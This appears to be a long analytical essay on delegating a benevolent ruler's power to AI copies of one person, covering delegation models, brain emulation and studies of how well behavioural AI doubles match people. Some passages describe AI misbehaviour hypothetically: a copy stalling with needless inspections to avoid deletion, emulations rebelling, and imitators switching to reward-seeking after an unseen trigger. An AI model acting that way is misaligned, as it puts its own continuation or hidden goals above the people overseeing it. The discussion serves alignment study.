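# Delegating a benevolent ruler's power to AI agents modelled on one mind: fidelity, drift and checks on authority

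## The proposal and the argument for it

Since the 1990s, writers on brain emulation and later on AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend) have considered a way for one person to govern more than one person can attend to. A ruler with supreme power hands decisions to a great many AI agents, each of which judges as the ruler would. A copy is any AI agent built to judge as one particular person would, by whatever method. The version of this proposal worth taking seriously has a benevolent ruler, who gives real weight to the good of everyone the ruler's decisions affect.

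Suppose such a ruler receives a million petitions a year, from villages short of grain or towns that want a bridge. Reading carefully, the ruler can settle about four each working day, or a thousand a year, so settling them all would take a thousand years. The ruler therefore keeps a thousand and gives the rest to 10,000 copies, each of which has a year to settle about a hundred.

Without copies, rulers have had to issue general rules, such as the same grain allowance for every village, that fit many villages badly, or appoint deputies to inspect the villages for them. But a deputy may own land in the village, or have a cousin who does, and a ruler who sees one petition in a thousand will rarely find out. A copy can inspect the village as a deputy does, and it seems to have no goals except the ruler's. Once one copy exists, adding another takes little more than the computer time to run it.

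### From emulated brains to executives' doubles

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson imagined software that models a particular brain closely enough to respond to any input as that brain would. He thought the most dramatic consequence was that people could copy such software. Two copies would be identical at first and then diverge as their experiences differed, and he expected some families of copies to be loyal to one another and others to fight. He was mainly interested in the labour market, and gave the example of a contract lawyer who copies herself until wages fall to the lowest level she will accept. His later book *The Age of Em* keeps to that theme and describes an emulated worker who is trained for a job and then copied a million times.

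Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) extended the idea from work to government and contains the closest early statement of the proposal. In it, a government tests one saved emulation thoroughly for loyalty, copies it to staff a whole bureaucracy, police force and army, and replaces each copy with a fresh one after a short spell of work, before its views can shift. Shulman's version did not include a benevolent ruler. He thought such a system could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or create a permanent totalitarianism. Holden Karnofsky's essay *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* similarly says that whoever controls the computers that simulated people live on could reset the whole community whenever its leadership or dominant religion changed. Karnofsky found this disturbing, though he noted that the same power could protect human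 rights permanently.

Nobody has emulated a human brain. The copies of people that exist in 2026 are behavioural copies, which imitate what a person says and does. Their makers take a language model, an AI system that has learned to produce text from a large amount of existing text, and give it one person's words, answers and choices, or train it on them.

Some of the people copied run large companies. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, wanted help with drafts, so he fed his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications to an agent built with Anthropic's model Claude. The Straits Times reported in *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) that he was so impressed that he opened the agent to his more than 1,000 employees. He faced the petition problem at the scale of a company, since he could not meet them all and the agent could.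 The Irish Times' *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff* (2026) described an early effort at Meta to train an animated character on its chief executive's mannerisms, tone, public statements and recent thinking about strategy. At Uber, staff built the double themselves. According to HCAMag's *Uber staff are using an AI clone of their CEO*, teams rehearse presentations in front of a "Dara AI" before they present to Dara Khosrowshahi.

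These doubles talk, advise and rehearse. No double in the accounts approves a budget or dismisses anyone, so the accounts show that busy people want copies but leave open whether a copy can be trusted with a decision. Doubles have limits even in conversation. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, offered his double for student meetings, but The Straits Times quoted him as saying, "They actually want to meet me."

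### Serving a person and replicating a person

Besides the character that speaks in Zuckerberg's place, Meta was building a separate "CEO agent" to support him in his work, for instance by fetching information quickly. Unlike the character, which replicates him, the CEO agent does not need to think as he does to serve him well, just as an accountant does not need to share a client's tastes.

Authority is separate from resemblance. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) discusses agents that shop, search and negotiate online for their users. It relies on an old principle of delegation, that a delegate exercises an entitlement the principal already holds and claims none of its own. Such an agent borrows its user's authority but need not resemble the user at all. Uber's Dara AI is a likeness with no authority. The proposal for a ruler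 combines authority with resemblance. The copies decide with the ruler's power, and they qualify to hold it because they judge as the ruler does.

Suppose the ruler tires by late afternoon and turns down petitions they would have granted when rested. Exact replicas of the tired ruler would refuse such petitions in every district at once, while an agent that serves the ruler's purposes would grant them.

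An agent built to serve its user can gradually come to replicate him without anyone planning it. In *Mark Zuckerberg is outsourcing his thinking to AI*, Julio Ottino and Brian Uzzi (2026) worry about Zuckerberg's CEO agent, not his animated character. He uses the agent to get answers that once came up through several layers of staff. Ottino and Uzzi argue that such an assistant learns from its user's questions, prompts and assumptions, and can give him back his own views in a more persuasive form while he seems to be consulting an outside intelligence.

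### The argument in five premises

The case for rule by copies depends on five premises.

1. The ruler is benevolent and judges well.
2. The copies reproduce that judgement in new cases, including ones the ruler has never considered.
3. They go on doing so as time passes.
4. Holding power worsens neither the ruler nor the copies.
5. If one of these conditions fails, someone can notice and correct the failure.

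Conclusion: the copies' rule is as good as the ruler's own.

The conclusion puts the copies level with a ruler who had time for every petition, so they share any flaws in that ruler's judgement. The first two premises therefore fail in different ways. If premise 2 is false, the agents depart from the ruler's judgement, and a town does not get the bridge that the ruler would have built. If premise 1 is false, the agents may faithfully carry out the ruler's mistaken judgements. For example, a ruler who distrusts any petition written in a minority language can treat at most a thousand petitions a year unfairly when working alone. Accurate copies extend the same distrust to the other 999,000, and making them more accurate worsens the problem.

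Premise 5 matters because nobody can be sure of the first four. If those held perfectly, there would be nothing to correct, and the conclusion would follow without premise 5. Someone who gives each of the four a 90 per cent chance, and treats them as independent, should give all four together about 66 per cent. Premise 5 is needed for the remaining third, the chance that at least one of them fails.

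The main attraction of copies, their likeness to the ruler, is also what most weakens this premise. Ottino and Uzzi separate two kinds of friction in an organisation. One comes from scheduling, approvals and paperwork, and they are glad to see AI remove it. The other comes from people who read the same evidence differently, or who remember that the plan failed three years ago. Human deputies are criticised for pursuing their own ends, but they also judge the evidence for themselves. Copies that share the ruler's blind spot will not report it, however many there are. Ottino and Uzzi argue from experience of organisations and offer no measurements, but the point hardly needs them, because anyone who is to notice an error in the ruler's judgement has to differ from the ruler in some way.

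### How much disagreement a ruler can afford

The ruler can gain from copies even if Premise 2 is only approximately true. A simple model from the economics of delegation gives the largest error the ruler can tolerate.

Let x be the decision the ruler would make in a given case after seeing all the facts. Across cases, x has an average m and a variance σ², the average squared distance from m. If the actual decision is d, the ruler's loss is (d − x)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. A ruler who cannot see the local facts does best with a general rule that sets d = m everywhere, which gives an average loss of σ² per case. A copy sees the facts, but its decisions differ from the ruler's by b, so the loss is b². Delegation is better than the general rule when b² is smaller than σ².

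The ruler would grant a village 20 sacks of grain on average, and the right grant varies between villages with a standard deviation (σ) of 1 sack. Giving every village 20 sacks produces an average loss of 1 unit per petition. A copy that inspects each village but always grants half a sack too little (b = 0.5) produces a loss of 0.25. Over the 999,000 petitions that the ruler cannot read, the total loss is 999,000 units under the uniform rule and 249,750 with the copies, so the ruler is far better off with the copies even though they are wrong in every case.

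That result depends on the quality of the rule and the pattern of the copy's errors. If separate allowances for hill and valley villages reduce the unexplained variation to σ = 0.4, the rule has an average loss of 0.16 and does better than the copy without any AI. When the copy's gap from the ruler changes from case to case, the average of the squared gaps replaces b², and rare large misses then dominate. A copy that matches the ruler exactly in 99 villages and misses by ten sacks in the hundredth agrees with the ruler 99 per cent of the time, but its average loss is 100 ÷ 100 = 1, no better than the uniform allowance.

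The ruler can also hand over part of a decision. Bengt Holmström, whose *On The Theory of Delegation* founded this line of work, studied a principal (the party with the authority) who chooses the range of decisions that a better-informed agent may take. A wide range lets the agent use what it knows but also act on its bias. Suppose the ruler allows grants of between 17 and 23 sacks. If the copy's ten-sack error would have given an average village 30 sacks, the village now gets 23. The squared loss falls from 100 to 9, and the average loss falls from 1 to roughly 0.09. The limit does some harm in the few villages that need 25.

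A ruler could ask the agent for advice instead of letting it decide. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares the two and finds that the principal does better to hand over control so long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. An agent that expects the ruler to correct for its bias will distort its reports, and the ruler loses information that the agent would have used if left alone. It is doubtful how far this applies to copies, because a copy that has honestly misread the ruler has no motive to distort its reports. Dessein's result is therefore weak grounds for giving up a veto over a copy. The stronger reason against advice is the ruler's time, since a million recommendations take about as long to check as a million petitions.

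Political scientists call the general lesson that principals should trust like-minded agents the ally principle. A perfect copy of the ruler looks like the limiting case, an ally with no bias (b = 0). But the principle comes from particular models, and Bendor and Meirowitz (2004) complained in *Spatial Models of Delegation* that few of these had gone beyond a core set of standard assumptions, which had limited the understanding of why anyone delegates. Two of these assumptions are that the agent can carry out exactly what it decides and that it already has the facts. When the agent must spend effort to find the facts, a slightly biased agent can, under some conditions, serve the principal better than an unbiased one, and a copy's likeness to the ruler is worth less if the copy does not make that effort.

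The losses so far are measured by the ruler's values, but the villagers may measure them differently. Suppose they are right that each village needs two sacks more than the ruler would grant. By their measure, the ruler's own decisions produce a loss of 2² = 4 per case. The uniform allowance produces a loss of 5, the same 4 plus the variance of 1. The copy grants half a sack less than the ruler, so it falls short by 2.5 sacks everywhere and produces a loss of 6.25. By the ruler's values, the loss is 0.25 with the copy and 1 with the uniform allowance, so the ruler appoints the copies, although the villagers would have been better off with the uniform allowance.

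## What it would take for an agent to share a person's judgement

The grain example described each copy only by b, the gap between its grants and the ruler's. Two copies can have the same gap on every petition so far and still disagree about the next one, because they decide on grants in different ways. Premise 2 is about new cases, so the ruler needs to know how a copy reaches its decisions as well as how often it agrees with the ruler.

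### Four kinds of fidelity

A copy can match the ruler's voice, answers, reasons or concerns. Each of these matches includes the ones before it, so a copy that has the ruler's reasons also gives the ruler's answers in the ruler's voice.

Fidelity of voice means sounding like the ruler, which Luc Brunet points out in *Identity from the Outside* (2026) is a higher standard than sounding human. In one Turing test he reviews, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human more than 70 per cent of the time when it played a persona, but the persona did not have to resemble any real person. A copy with the ruler's voice could still judge differently from the ruler, writing letters that the ruler's secretary would take for genuine but that refuse grain to villages the ruler would feed.

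Fidelity of answers means deciding each case as the ruler would. Suppose the ruler sends extra grain wherever the harvest has failed, and in the recorded years it failed only in the hills. A copy that sends extra grain only to hill villages matches every decision on record. But if a flood ruins the valley's harvest, the copy will send the valley its usual 20 sacks, while the ruler would have sent more.

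An agent has fidelity of reasons when the same considerations produce its decisions as produce the person's. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses this idea to distinguish an emulation, which behaves like the original "for the same underlying reasons", from a simulation, which only matches the original's outputs. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can reproduce the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it has none.

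Fidelity of concern means that the agent cares about the same things as the person. It can fail even when their reasoning is identical, because some of a person's reasons refer to that person. If a ruler thinks "I must survive this winter", an exact replica will have the same thought about its own survival rather than the ruler's.

### Scanning a brain

To emulate a brain, researchers record its activity during life, because they cannot tell from the wiring alone how fast or how strongly each cell responds. After the person dies, researchers harden the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, image the slices and trace every neuron through them. Then they write a computer model in which each neuron follows a rule for responding to its inputs, fit the model to the recordings and connect it to a simulated or robotic body.

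Scanning a brain in enough detail to emulate it destroys the brain, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) describes what look like fundamental physical barriers to getting that much detail from a living one. Unless someone overcomes them, a ruler cannot decide a thousand petitions personally and leave the rest to emulations, because the emulations could start work only after the ruler's death.

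By late 2026, brain emulation has reached the fruit fly. In March, Eon Systems showed a model of a fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and roughly fifty million connections, driving a simulated body that walks and grooms. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model cannot form memories. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many, and nobody has yet mapped the wiring of a whole mouse brain. Max Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that paying people to check the traced neurons would alone cost $7 billion to $21 billion for a mouse, though AI has been cutting that cost quickly. Schons optimistically guesses that the first human emulation will come in the late 2040s, but says it could easily take another 20 to 50 years.

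Memory is the harder gap for the ruler. Most emulation work keeps the strength of the connections between neurons fixed, and the 2026 memo suggests that such an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, which is too short to read a petition. To run for longer, an emulation needs the rules by which experience changes the connections, but present methods cannot observe those changes across an intact brain. The memo predicts that slightly wrong rules would have an effect like that of long-term drug use, in which the person is still recognisable but their learning, emotions and personality have shifted. The ruler's acquaintances might still recognise the emulation's voice but be puzzled by its decisions.

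Very capable AI would shorten all this, but the same author doubts it could bring the work much below a year, because laboratory-grown neurons take one to three months to mature and a mouse should be emulated before a human. At the memo's figure of $20,000 to $80,000 an hour for each emulation, running 10,000 at once would cost $200 million to $800 million an hour.

In November 2026 Stanford University announced a project that will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether the project is feasible or useful. The project's main scanner measures blood oxygenation and flow, and Zanichelli and colleagues consider that kind of imaging too coarse for emulation.

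### Imitating the person, or consulting a model of the person

Imitation needs only a record of what someone did. Builders pair situations with the person's responses and adjust a model until it gives high probability to the responses the person chose. In a new situation, the model estimates how likely each response is and picks one accordingly. Today's behavioural copies come from this method and from the cheaper practice of giving a language model the person's words to read. It is uncertain how long a copy could pass for the original among people who know that person. Brunet found tests that last minutes and tests that compare questionnaire answers, but no published study in which people dealt with a copy for weeks or months to see when they noticed a difference.

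A different design keeps the agent separate from the model of the person. The agent watches the ruler, builds a model of what the ruler wants, uses it to judge the likely outcome of each possible action, and takes the action it judges best. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a formal version, in which the agent starts unsure of a person's goals and infers them from what the person does. The model can leave out a good deal, such as how someone bends her wrist when flossing, an example from Cole Wyeth's *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025).

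One commenter on Wyeth's essay suggested training an AI to understand the world in general and then extracting its model of the ruler. The agent could use that model to work out how the ruler would judge a distant village if the ruler knew the facts about it. Past behaviour may not reveal that judgement. Finding the model of the ruler within the AI's representation of the world is still an open problem, and both Wyeth and the commenter expect this approach to be harder than imitation.

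### Wyeth's four claims

Wyeth imagines scanning a person's brain and running the emulation faster than the original. If the emulation still cares about what the original cares about, then a more capable agent can be aligned with a less capable one. He suggests there may be essentially no other way to achieve this. He separates the claims that emulation is sufficient for such alignment from the claims that it is necessary.

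| Claim | What it asserts | Wyeth's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weak upload sufficiency | A typical emulation cares at least a little about its original | Confident |
| Strong upload sufficiency | An emulation can be almost perfectly aligned with its original, even to the point of acting purely as her agent | Roughly true of some people, not of all |
| Weak upload necessity | In practice it is very hard to build a smarter agent aligned with a typical person unless an emulation of her is at its core | Believes the necessity claims more strongly than the sufficiency claims |
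| Strong upload necessity | Nobody can build a perfectly aligned successor that is not an emulation | Reasonably plausible, with a decent chance of holding for nearly everyone |

Rule by copies needs strong sufficiency. Wyeth illustrates weak sufficiency with an emulation that gains supreme power and uses it to protect its original and improve her life. That would give the villages little assurance of being ruled well. He supports both claims mostly by introspection. He would not exploit his own emulation, and he does not think he would scheme against his original if he were the emulation. He accepts that an emulation might rebel if its original forced it to work constantly for no reward. This could apply to the ruler's copies, since each would settle a hundred petitions and no reward has been mentioned.

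If an emulation is necessary, as claimed, then an agent that consults a model of the ruler offers no real alternative, because its model would have to grow until it was an emulation. A commenter objected that any powerful goal-seeking program will build an accurate model of the people it deals with, whether it serves them or not. Wyeth answered that building a model of someone differs from making that model central to one's decisions. The distinction is fair, but it does not show that an agent without an emulation must fail.

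Wyeth's own best counterexample is the committed altruist. Truly selfless people may be closely aligned with one another even though none is an emulation of another, but Wyeth suspects that each would build a slightly different ideal world. Still, a benevolent ruler is such an altruist. The more the ruler's values concern the villagers, the more safely the ruler can copy those values. The ruler also has less need of a copy, because any capable agent that cared about the villagers in the same way would do as well.

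Wyeth also relies on the idea that a person's values may be about as complex as their mind, so that finding out exactly what they value pretty much requires running the mind. A commenter replied that if there are facts about how to turn muddled feelings into definite preferences, many people's emulations might never discover them, and an emulation would then be the wrong successor. Wyeth said his plan needs only some of the emulated people to get this right, and he wants to emulate more than ten at first and eventually perhaps everyone. But if all the copies come from one ruler and one copy fails to discover these facts, the others probably will too.

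### A copy that learns of its deletion

Indexical values refer to the person who holds them. Wyeth, for example, wants to solve mathematical problems himself for the next ten thousand years, and it would not be enough for someone else to solve them. An emulation with such values can serve its original only if it can apply them to the original instead of itself, and Wyeth grants that this may fail when the values are strongly indexical. A ruler who wants the villages fed can pass that wish to 10,000 copies without trouble, but if the ruler wants to hold the throne, each copy may want it for itself.

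Suppose one copy has settled sixty of its hundred petitions, each exactly as the ruler would have, and then learns that the ruler will delete it after the hundredth. It could finish the other forty in the usual time, or it could order a second inspection of every village, which is easy to justify and would keep it running for months.

An emulation does what the ruler would do in its place, so it finishes its work if the ruler would accept death for the good of the realm. If the ruler would cling to life instead, the emulation orders the inspections and is still faithful to the ruler's character. Nobody could have told from the first sixty petitions which it would do, because none of them affected its survival.

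A behavioural copy has no record of the ruler facing deletion, so it has to extrapolate from the most similar material it has, perhaps the ruler's letters during an illness, or stories in the language model's training text about people and machines in the same position. The ruler has little basis for predicting how the copy will behave.

The agent that consults a model of the ruler does best here, so long as its builders chose the right question for it to ask. The right question is what the ruler wants done with this agent, and the answer is to finish the petitions and stop. If the agent instead asks what the ruler would do when facing deletion, it gets the emulation's answer. A builder who aims only at likeness could easily choose that question.

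A copy of the ruler that values its own survival has a private interest in every petition whose outcome could keep it running. This weakens the argument for preferring copies to human deputies, which was that a deputy may have a private interest in a case, such as a cousin in the village.

Brunet proposes a "delegate", a partial copy whose task and lifespan are limited from the start and which leaves a final report for the original. If the delegate has real stakes in the task and nobody can restore it, he regards its termination as genuine and morally serious. A copy that can be reset may be less faithful to the original. Brunet conjectures that an agent that knows others can undo its mistakes will not stay as cautious as a person who has to live with them. Nobody has yet run the experiment he designed to test this.

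### Whether a predictor thinks like the person

A behavioural copy comes from training in prediction, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a person is harder than being one. For example, a web page might list the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. Its writer only had to choose two primes and multiply them, but a reader who wants to predict the primes from the product has to factor it. Similarly, predicting which mistakes people will make takes work, even though people make them without effort.

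*Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same argument with an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar. If she got drunk herself, she would start to confuse one drunk with another and her predictions would get worse, so training that rewards good predictions would keep her sober. Likewise, a copy could predict that the ruler will be tired at five o'clock and refuse a petition, without having anything like tiredness itself. It would then give the same answer as the ruler, but not for the same reasons.

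Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay agreed that training in prediction goes on rewarding ability beyond the human level, but one objected that this describes the training task and leaves open what kind of mechanism the training produces. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) treats an AI assistant as something like a character that a language model has learned to simulate. It sets out a range of views about what lies behind the character, from an outer agent that manipulates it for the agent's own purposes to something like a neutral operating system on which it runs.

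The outer agent is much more dangerous to the ruler than the operating system. A neutral mechanism that computes the ruler's decisions correctly gives b = 0, however strange its internal workings. Yudkowsky's argument makes it likely that a very good predictor works differently from the person, but does not establish that the predictor has any goals.

Wyeth thinks the argument is sound but looks for a way around it. If what the imitator could see fully determined the person's next action, running a model of the person and predicting the person would be equally hard, and the actress would have no advantage. So he proposes training on recordings from the person's brain as well as on behaviour. An imitator with fresh recordings could cheat by checking whether the person had just made a choice, so the recordings should become more out of date as training proceeds. Nearly all present behavioural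 copies start from a large language model, but he would start from an untrained network, because a large language model might already be smarter than the person it was supposed to imitate.

### Whether imitation is safe

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter make the optimistic case in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025). They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI trained to imitate people would therefore be imitating them very badly if it took control and let everyone die, and training pushes it towards accurate imitation.

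Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve some part of the imitator taking over for its own ends. According to one, an imitator that can simulate human planning must contain a planner, and the planner will find that controlling people helps with almost any goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a planner works out what a human would do and has no means of carrying out a plan of its own. According to another, a hidden agent could imitate well during training so that it can act freely afterwards. They answer that during training such an agent would only be approving the work of the part that really imitates. Because this approval takes no intelligence, training would probably put that part of the network to better use. They admit that this argument is not conclusive.

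The basic argument that imitating a person is safe is less reassuring for a ruler than for humanity at large. Under that argument, total control is a sign that the imitation has gone wrong, but here the ruler already has supreme power and gives it to the copies. It is still true that few people would accept extinction, but a ruler's copies could do a great deal of harm short of that.

Cohen is also less optimistic about unfamiliar situations. With Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, he showed in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that an ideal imitator must assign some probability to acts the person would never commit, because it has too little information to rule them out. Suppose the ruler would never seize a village's whole harvest, but the imitator puts the probability at 1 in 1,000. A copy that acts on those probabilities would seize about a thousand harvests over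 999,000 petitions.

The problem grows when developers train an imitator further to earn a reward, as they do with leading language models. They usually add a penalty for straying from the original imitator. One hypothesis about the ruler is that he or she judges petitions in the usual way, and another is that the ruler does so until the first eclipse and then does whatever earns the most reward. If no eclipse has occurred, both fit every decision on record. The imitator in the proof halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of length, so if the eclipse clause adds ten bits, the second hypothesis has about a thousandth of the weight of the first. After an eclipse, the agent can follow the second hypothesis for a total penalty of about ten bits, however many decisions it then makes. The penalty would be infinite if it were measured against the real ruler, who would never behave that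 way.

More data hardly helps, because there is nearly always some simple event that hasn't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a real language model and described the result as "not catastrophic, but it is bad".

One remedy is an imitator that asks the person for help when it is unsure. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proves a limit on how likely an event can become with the imitator in charge if it would have been unlikely with the person in charge throughout. The requests for help also soon become rare. The ideal version needs too much computation to run, so nobody has tested it on the problem of the eclipse. Answering the requests would also take up the ruler's time. If each of 10,000 copies asked one question a year, and each question took as long as a petition, the ruler would need ten years to answer one year's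 questions, so the copies would have to share the answers.

Wyeth agrees that imitation with very large networks is probably unsafe by default, but considers this a fairly ordinary engineering problem that researchers increasingly understand. A commenter replied that failure in unfamiliar situations has long been a problem in machine learning, and that they knew of little progress on it. The ruler would be safest assuming that a copy may fail on any petition that differs from the ones it learned from.

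### A faithful copy of a bad person

Even if all these problems were solved, the agents would still share any flaws in the ruler's character. One commenter on Wyeth's essay described meeting a chief executive who was charming and almost completely amoral. The commenter also had distant ancestors who left a country where they could worship freely to found communities where nobody could disagree. The commenter thought that an AI perfectly aligned with people like these could threaten humanity as much as a hostile machine would. Wyeth considers this a much smaller risk than AI that is aligned with nobody. If some of the emulated people turned out to be evil, he expects the others to band together and enforce norms, as people do now. This check would be missing if every copy came from the same ruler, because there would be no other people to enforce the norms.

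## How closely present AI copies match the people they are built from

Researchers can already test premise 2 on behavioural copies, though so far they have mostly used ordinary people and survey questions. They build a copy from some of what a person has said, ask the person and the copy the same new questions, and compare the answers.

### A thousand people and their interviews

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 people who together resembled the US adult population. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours about their life story and their views on subjects such as policing. To make each copy, the researchers gave a language model the full transcript and told it to imitate that person. The people and their copies then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' circumstances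 and opinions. Two weeks later, the people answered the same questions again.

When asked again two weeks later, the people repeated 81 per cent of their own answers. The copies matched 69 per cent of the people's answers. Dividing 69 by 81 gives the widely quoted result that the copies were 85 per cent as accurate as the people themselves.

The division makes sense because a copy shouldn't be expected to match a person better than that person matches themselves. The copies got 69 per cent of the answers right, which the division raises to 85 per cent. That figure does not mean they captured 85 per cent of what sets one person apart from another. Random guessing would match about 27 per cent of the answers, or 33 per cent after the same division. Copies that had only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 71 per cent, so most of the 85 per cent could be reached without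 an interview.

In a late-2026 revision, Park and colleagues reran the test with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and gave some copies survey answers as well as the interview. Those copies matched 72.8 per cent of the answers, against 79.5 per cent for the people themselves. Giving everyone the most common answer to each question would have matched 59.3 per cent, so the copies closed 13.5 points of the 20.2-point gap between that baseline and the people's own score. The copies also agreed with their own person more often (73 per cent) than with a model that had no information about the person (64 per cent), which is good evidence that they had picked up something individual.

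Some of that success came from questions whose answers follow from facts about a person's life. The interviews stated the answers to about one question in ten and gave grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, the model could infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. A ruler's copies could draw similar inferences about the ruler's life, but deciding petitions requires the ruler's judgement.

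### Nineteen new experiments

Much of the later work uses Twin-2K-500, a public collection of more than 500 answers from each of over 2,000 Americans, covering personality, reasoning and attitudes to money. Its creators built copies from these answers and reported an accuracy equal to 88 per cent of people's own consistency when answering the same questions twice. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, objected that the test relied on well-known experiments, which may have been in the language model's training data. They invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, which they preregistered by recording in advance what they would measure. The studies covered 164 outcomes, from willingness to share a news article to attitudes towards hiring by algorithm.

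They measure accuracy by dividing the gap between the person's answer and the copy's by the range of the scale, then subtracting the result from one. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the copy answers 6, the gap is one step out of six and the accuracy is 0.833. They also measure the correlation between people's answers and their copies' answers. It is near 1 when people who give high answers have copies that give high answers, and near 0 when the two are unrelated.

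| What the model had about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 background facts, such as age, income, religion and party | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 500 answers improved accuracy by only 0.014 over a model with no information about the person. The gain of 0.002 over a model given only background facts could easily be chance. Peng and colleagues compare the correlation of about 0.20 to that between height and intelligence.

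The fuller copies were better at ranking people than at predicting their exact ratings. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Copies made from background facts might answer 3 for both, while copies made from all the answers might give 3 and 5. Every copy is off by one point, but the fuller copies put the two people in the right order. A correct ranking is little use to a ruler who needs an exact quantity, such as the right number of sacks.

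The copies went wrong in five recognisable ways, one of which Peng and colleagues call insufficient individuation. The copies' answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the answers the model gave with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. A related fault is stereotyping. The full copies' answers were closer still to those of copies made from background facts alone, so a devout ruler who wanted easier divorce would tend to get copies with a typical believer's view of it.

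The copies were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, which Peng and colleagues call representation bias. The model also introduced ideological biases. The copies were more inclined than the people they represented to believe that others are fair and trustworthy, to pay tax for everyone's healthcare and to accept algorithms in hiring.

The remaining distortion is hyper-rationality. The copies knew facts that the people did not, and avoided common errors of reasoning. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same with other models. In a scenario that tests whether people prefer harm from doing nothing to harm from acting, about 45 per cent of people typically refuse a vaccine. Copies on five models refused it between 0.2 and 9.4 per cent of the time. Copies that reason better than the ruler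 no longer make the ruler's decisions, even if the better reasoning may seem welcome.

Richer records of a person help with most of these faults. In the late-2026 tests by Park and colleagues, building copies from interviews and surveys together removed roughly half of seven measured distortions, compared with building them from background facts, but had no measurable effect on hyper-rationality.

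### One answer taken apart

A copy can have high accuracy but a weak correlation because most answers lie fairly near the average. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) separates the two by splitting each answer into parts.

Suppose a survey asks people how strongly they support selling part of the grain reserve to pay for a school, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average answer is 50 and the ruler answers 80, a deviation of 30 points. If the ruler answered the same question every month, the answers might average 74. Six of the 30 points are noise, perhaps from the ruler's mood that day, and 24 are stable. Suppose the ruler also tends to answer 4 points higher than other people whatever the question. Then 4 of the 24 stable points come from that tendency, and the other 20 are the ruler's particular view of this proposal.

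80 = 50 (average answer) + 4 (general tendency) + 20 (view of this question) + 6 (noise)

Individual fidelity means matching how this person differs from the average person, and it depends on the 4 and the 20. A copy that answered 50 would have no individual fidelity, but its accuracy on Peng and colleagues' measure would still be 0.70.

People in the Twin-2K-500 survey answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, so Ahn and colleagues could separate stable differences between people from noise. Of the variance in people's deviations from the average, 61.2 per cent was stable and 38.8 per cent was noise. Nearly all of the stable part, 54.8 of the 61.2 points, was specific to the question rather than a general tendency. The AI copies recovered about a third of people's general tendencies but only about a tenth of the question-specific part, whereas a person's own earlier answer to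 the same question recovered 58 per cent of that part.

For the school, these shares put the copy close to the average. If someone rescaled the copies' answers to minimize their squared errors, a copy would on average reflect a tenth of a 20-point view (2 points) and a third of a 4-point tendency (about 1 point). The ruler's copy would answer about 53.

In all four data sets that Ahn and colleagues examined, the average answer predicted people better than their copies did. On Twin-2K-500, people's own consistency was 81.6, the average answer scored 75.6 and the copies scored 72.7. Dividing by people's consistency, as in the 85 per cent result, gives the copies 89 per cent and the average answer 93 per cent. The comparison slightly favours the average, which exists only after many people have answered the question, and nobody will have polled the public on a new petition. Even so, a high score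 of this kind is no evidence that a copy matches its particular person.

Fine-tuning, or further training on people's answers, made the copies recover less of the question-specific part. The amount fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points of the variance on the 19 new studies, and from 5.67 to 0.52 on Twin-2K-500. Yet on the new studies, the fine-tuned copies' answers became almost as varied as people's. A ruler might mistake that variety for individuality, although the copies were departing from the average in the wrong places.

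Park and colleagues had more success with a smaller open model fine-tuned on participants' answers. It matched 75.2 per cent of the General Social Survey answers, but its training covered the same tasks as the test. Testing on new tasks made a large difference in another of Ahn and colleagues' data sets. A model fine-tuned on 170 experiments explained 7.57 per cent of the variance in people's deviations in those experiments, but only 0.73 per cent in 40 experiments left out of its training. The lower figure is the relevant one for premise 2.

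### Dividing money and judging people

Park and colleagues also had people play five games for real money, including the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give to another. That decision is much closer to settling a petition than answering a survey is, since survey respondents have nothing at stake.

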